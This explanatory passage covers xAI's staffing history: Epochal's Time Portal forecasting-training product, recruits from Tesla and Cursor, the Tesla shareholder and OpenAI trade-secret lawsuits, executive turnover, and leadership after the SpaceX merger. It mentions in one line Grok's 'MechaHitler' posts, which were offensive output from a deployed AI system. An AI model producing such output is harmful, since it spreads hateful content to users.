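On 24 November 2026, Zhang, Dai and Kroiss launched Epochal, a company that aims to teach AI to forecast events. According to Constantin's *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* (2026), Zhang put in $100 million of his own money, and the company has named no other investors.

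The company's first product, Time Portal, helps train AI agents to forecast. Questions about the future take weeks or years to resolve, so it is quicker to practice on questions about the past, but an agent with access to today's internet can look up what happened. Time Portal shows the agent the web as it stood at a chosen moment in the past 30 years, using an archive of more than a trillion pages. The agent works on a simulated computer whose clock, software and downloads match that moment, so that nothing reveals the real date.

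Epochal tested this by having agents forecast 347 live questions from Kalshi and Polymarket, prediction markets where people bet on events. Some weeks later, it ran the same questions through Time Portal. The two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.98, which means that the agents behaved almost exactly as they had when the future was unknown. The correlation doesn't measure the forecasts' accuracy. A test over a few weeks also doesn't settle what happens with much older questions, whose answers a model may remember from training even when the archive hides them. Epochal has not said how it collected the pages or whether it has licenses for them.

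Less is known about what the others have done. In August 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that Wu had bought a 12-acre estate in Hillsborough, California, for about $70 million, one of the state's most expensive home sales of the year. Wu had not confirmed the purchase, and Free Press Journal's *xAI Co-Founder Tony Yuhuai Wu Reportedly Buys ₹670 Crore California Mansion* named no new employer for him. Ba, Pohlen and Nordeen have not announced new ventures near the scale of River AI or Epochal.

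## Later senior recruits and who runs the company now

xAI's best-known recruits after July 2023 came mainly from Tesla and other AI companies, while its legal and finance chiefs came from outside AI research. Two finance chiefs in a row lasted about half a year or less. Michael Nicolls and Michael Truell, the two senior executives listed under Musk in December 2026, had both arrived that year.

| Person | Came from | Role | Joined | Left |
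|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabio Aguilera-Convers | Tesla | Technical staff | 2023 | – |
| Ethan Knight | Tesla | Engineer | March 2024 | – |
| Robert Keele | Own law practice | General counsel | May 2024 | August 2025 |
| Uday Ruddarraju | Robinhood | Head of infrastructure engineering | – | July 2025 |
| Mike Liberatore | Airbnb | Finance chief | April 2025 | July 2025 |
| Dustin Tran | Google DeepMind | Researcher | 2025 | – |
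| Anthony Armstrong | Banking (formerly Morgan Stanley) | Finance chief | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg | Cursor | Coding products | March 2026 | – |
| Michael Nicolls | SpaceX | President | April 2026 | In post |
| Michael Truell | Cursor | Chief product officer | August 2026 | In post |

A dash means that the public record does not firmly establish a date.

### Recruits from Tesla

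Ross Nordeen, one of the co-founders, came from Tesla, and others from Tesla soon followed. Fabio Aguilera-Convers was at xAI by November 2023, when Beltran listed him as a member of its technical staff, a title that AI companies give to both junior and senior people. He had spent more than 11 years at Tesla, most recently as senior manager of data annotation for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Annotators label and grade the examples that a model learns from. They became xAI's largest division, until the company laid off about 500 of them in September 2025.

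Ethan Knight's move attracted much more attention. He had overseen a Tesla team working on computer vision for self-driving, and in March 2024 he became the fourth Tesla engineer to join xAI, according to a report in The Information quoted by Electrek. Musk ran both companies, so he had in effect hired an AI specialist away from Tesla.

Musk replied on X that Knight "was going to join OpenAI, so it was either xAI or them". He added that OpenAI had been recruiting Tesla engineers with "massive compensation offers" and that Tesla was raising its AI engineers' pay in response, Turner reported for Bloomberg. Hetzner (2024) was skeptical, writing that Musk had to explain to shareholders why he was draining talent from their company into his private ones.

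Knight may well have had an offer from OpenAI, but that would mean only that Tesla was about to lose him. Tesla's shareholders could still ask why Musk, its chief executive, hadn't tried harder to keep him there. Musk also had a financial interest in where Knight went. Fortune (2024) pointed out in May that Tesla was staking its future on self-driving cars and humanoid robots, so it could end up competing with xAI for engineers and computing power.

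### The Tesla shareholders' lawsuit

Some of those shareholders sued Musk and Tesla's board on 13 June 2024, accusing them of breaching their duties to the company. The plaintiffs were a Cleveland pension fund for bakers and Teamsters and two individual investors, Daniel Hazen and Michael Giampietro. Their suit was derivative, meaning that they sued on Tesla's behalf and any damages would normally go to the company.

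Tesla shareholders suing Musk accused him of "brazen disloyalty" and said that at least 11 Tesla employees had moved to xAI, according to National Technology News' *Musk faces Tesla shareholder lawsuit over alleged AI company diversion*. They also objected that he had sent X a large shipment of Nvidia AI chips meant for Tesla. That January, Musk had written that he would prefer to build AI products outside Tesla unless he had about 25 percent of its votes.

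Musk said Tesla had no room for the chips, Techyes' *Tesla shareholder lawsuit elon musk xai rival compete* reported. The 12,000 H100 processors went to X, which was still a separate company from xAI, and Tesla was to receive chips from X's later orders in exchange. If that happened, Tesla's chips were only delayed. The staff moves are therefore more central to the complaint, because Tesla could not get Knight back through a similar exchange.

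No court has ruled on any of this, because the case stalled over where the shareholders should have filed it. In April 2024, Tesla announced that it planned to move its legal home from Delaware to Texas and to require that derivative suits be filed in Texas courts. Its shareholders approved the move a few hours after the xAI suit was filed in the Delaware Court of Chancery. Two other suits against Musk had been filed there in the preceding three weeks.

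On 13 April 2026 Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed all three lawsuits. The shareholders argued that they had followed the rules in force on the day they sued. David answered that a company may sometimes apply a later rule to an existing case. She considered this a strong example because Tesla had announced the rule before anyone sued and adopted it while the cases were still at their opening stage. She declined to consider whether Texas law was worse for shareholders, because Tesla's own shareholders had chosen it. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Chancery Rejects “Race to the Courthouse” in Enforcing Texas Exclusive Forum* (2026) sets out her reasoning.

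The shareholders appealed to Delaware's Supreme Court on 13 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026), and the court does not appear to have ruled. A loss could end the case in practice. Texas now lets companies restrict derivative suits, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026) stressed, and in 2025 Tesla adopted a rule that only holders of at least 3 percent of its shares may bring one. At a valuation of $1 trillion, that is a $30 billion stake. A court might not apply the rule to events from 2023 and 2024, but if it did, very few investors would own enough shares to continue.

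### Recruits from other AI companies

Most of xAI's later researchers had no public title beyond "technical staff", which makes it hard to tell who was senior. Dustin Tran, one of the better-documented cases, left Google DeepMind for xAI in 2025 after helping to develop the Gemini models. No equally prominent researcher seems to have moved from OpenAI to xAI after the founding.

Haotian Liu came from academia, where he was the lead author of LLaVA, an early open model that could answer questions about images. He worked closely with the co-founder Guodong Zhang, and Bloomberg listed both men among the high-profile exits of March 2026.

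xAI was already recruiting from Cursor by then. Cursor makes a popular program in which AI helps people write software, and Musk had just admitted that xAI's own coding tools couldn't compete. Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, who had earlier founded the encrypted email service Skiff together, moved from Cursor to xAI by the middle of March. The same week, Musk apologized to the "many talented people" whom xAI had turned down or never interviewed, and said he and a colleague were going back through the rejected applications, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

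The apology suggests Musk thought xAI had made poor hiring decisions as well as losing people. It was also practical, because xAI needed candidates quickly and past applicants might still be interested.

### Departures to OpenAI and the trade-secrets suit

Several people left xAI for OpenAI. Kyle Kosic, the first co-founder to leave, returned to OpenAI in 2024. At the time, Mathews (2024) found that the rest of the original team still appeared to be in place. In July 2025 Uday Ruddarraju, xAI's head of infrastructure engineering, and Mike Dalton, an infrastructure engineer, joined the OpenAI team that builds the computing systems for its models. Both had worked on xAI's Colossus data center. Fast construction was one of xAI's clearest advantages, so losing them probably hurt the company more than one would expect from their job titles.

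That September xAI sued OpenAI in federal court in California, alleging that OpenAI had poached employees to get xAI's source code and other secrets. OpenAI replied that people were leaving xAI "of their own volition", in the words of Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI on 24 February 2026 but let xAI try again. She wrote that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). xAI had accused two of them of taking source code while they were in touch with an OpenAI recruiter, but it had not alleged that the recruiter told them to, according to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*.

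The second version of the suit centered on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer. It included a claim that OpenAI had encouraged a new hire to discuss work done for a previous employer. Lin dismissed the suit again on 15 June, this time permanently. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she held that asking a recruit about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. She found that xAI had at most described OpenAI passively receiving information, which does not break the federal trade-secrets law. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she called further attempts "futile".

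Her ruling does not settle whether Li took anything. xAI's separate lawsuit against him and an FBI investigation were both still under way in June, according to heise online's *AI secrets*.

On 13 July xAI gave notice of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Hours later OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs. To win them, OpenAI must show that xAI sued in bad faith, which is much harder than showing that xAI was wrong (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*). OpenAI argues that xAI sued to discourage its own staff from leaving (Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026)). No ruling on the appeal or the costs appears to have been reported.

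Musk's positions in the two disputes are hard to reconcile. He defended Knight's move by saying that Knight was leaving Tesla anyway, which is similar to OpenAI's defense of its own hiring. If anything, the argument is stronger for OpenAI, because it owed xAI no loyalty, whereas Musk was running the company that Knight left.

### The legal and finance chiefs

xAI also had trouble keeping the executives who managed its contracts and money. Robert Keele had just started his own law practice when he became general counsel in May 2024. He announced his departure in August 2025, saying that he didn't see enough of his two young children. He spoke warmly of working with Musk, but also acknowledged that their worldviews differed. Lily Lim, a lawyer who had joined xAI the year before, took over the legal team.

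In 2023 Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's family office, was also xAI's finance chief. Mike Liberatore, a finance executive from Airbnb, took the job in April 2025, left around the end of July and then joined OpenAI. He later wrote online that he had spent 102 days at xAI, working in the office seven days a week for more than 120 hours a week, and that he loved working hard. He did not say that he left because of the hours.

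*The Wall Street Journal* gave a different explanation for some of that summer's exits, reporting in September 2025 that several executives had left after clashing with Birchall and another close Musk adviser, John Hering, over how the company was managed and the state of its finances. If that is right, xAI's executives had to share authority with advisers whose standing came from their relationship with Musk. Keele's family reasons could also be true.

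Anthony Armstrong, who had advised Musk on buying Twitter while at Morgan Stanley, became xAI's finance chief in October 2025. He left in April 2026, according to The Information, and appears not to have given a public reason. He may have left because of the SpaceX merger, since SpaceX already had a finance chief and was preparing to go public.

Linda Yaccarino, who ran X rather than the AI business, also left during this period. A former advertising executive at NBCUniversal, she had become X's chief executive in June 2023 and came under xAI when it bought X's parent company in March 2025. She gave no reason when she announced her resignation on 9 July 2025, the day after Grok's "MechaHitler" posts, but *The New York Times* reported that she had told colleagues of her plans before the posts appeared.

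### Leadership since April 2026

On 10 April 2026, two weeks after the last co-founder left, Musk put Michael Nicolls in charge of xAI as its president. Nicolls was a senior vice president at SpaceX who worked on Starlink, its satellite internet service. In May Musk said that xAI would stop being a separate company and become SpaceX's AI division, responsible for both Grok and X.

Nicolls had helped run Starlink, a large engineering operation, which is useful experience for a business that depends on data centers. But he was not known for AI research, unlike the leaders Musk chose in 2023, when he built the company around researchers.

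In the spring xAI recruited Milich and Ginsberg, who knew the product side, from Cursor. On 21 April xAI announced a deal that gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year, or to pay it $10 billion for their work together. SpaceX chose to buy on 16 June, paying in its own shares, and completed the purchase on 14 August. Investors had valued Cursor the previous November at $29.3 billion, about half what SpaceX paid.

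The two companies were working together well before the sale closed. In July they were preparing to release their first joint model, which they had delayed by a few days to make it more efficient, according to *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026). An internal memo compared the model with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Michael Truell, who co-founded Cursor and led it as chief executive, is now listed as chief product officer of SpaceXSI, the renamed xAI. He is the clearest example of a senior leader who joined through the purchase of Cursor. His background fits Musk's complaint about coding tools because Cursor had become popular with programmers while relying heavily on other laboratories' models. Cursor had also trained coding models, but building a general model such as Grok from scratch is a larger job.

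It isn't clear who leads that work. The co-founders who had led research, pretraining and reasoning had all left by the end of March, and public accounts don't clearly establish a successor to any of them. In June, *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, named several core engineers who had stayed, including Ronghang Hu, formerly of Meta, and Long Zhao, formerly of Google. It described them as engineers with shares in the company, not as heads of training or research.
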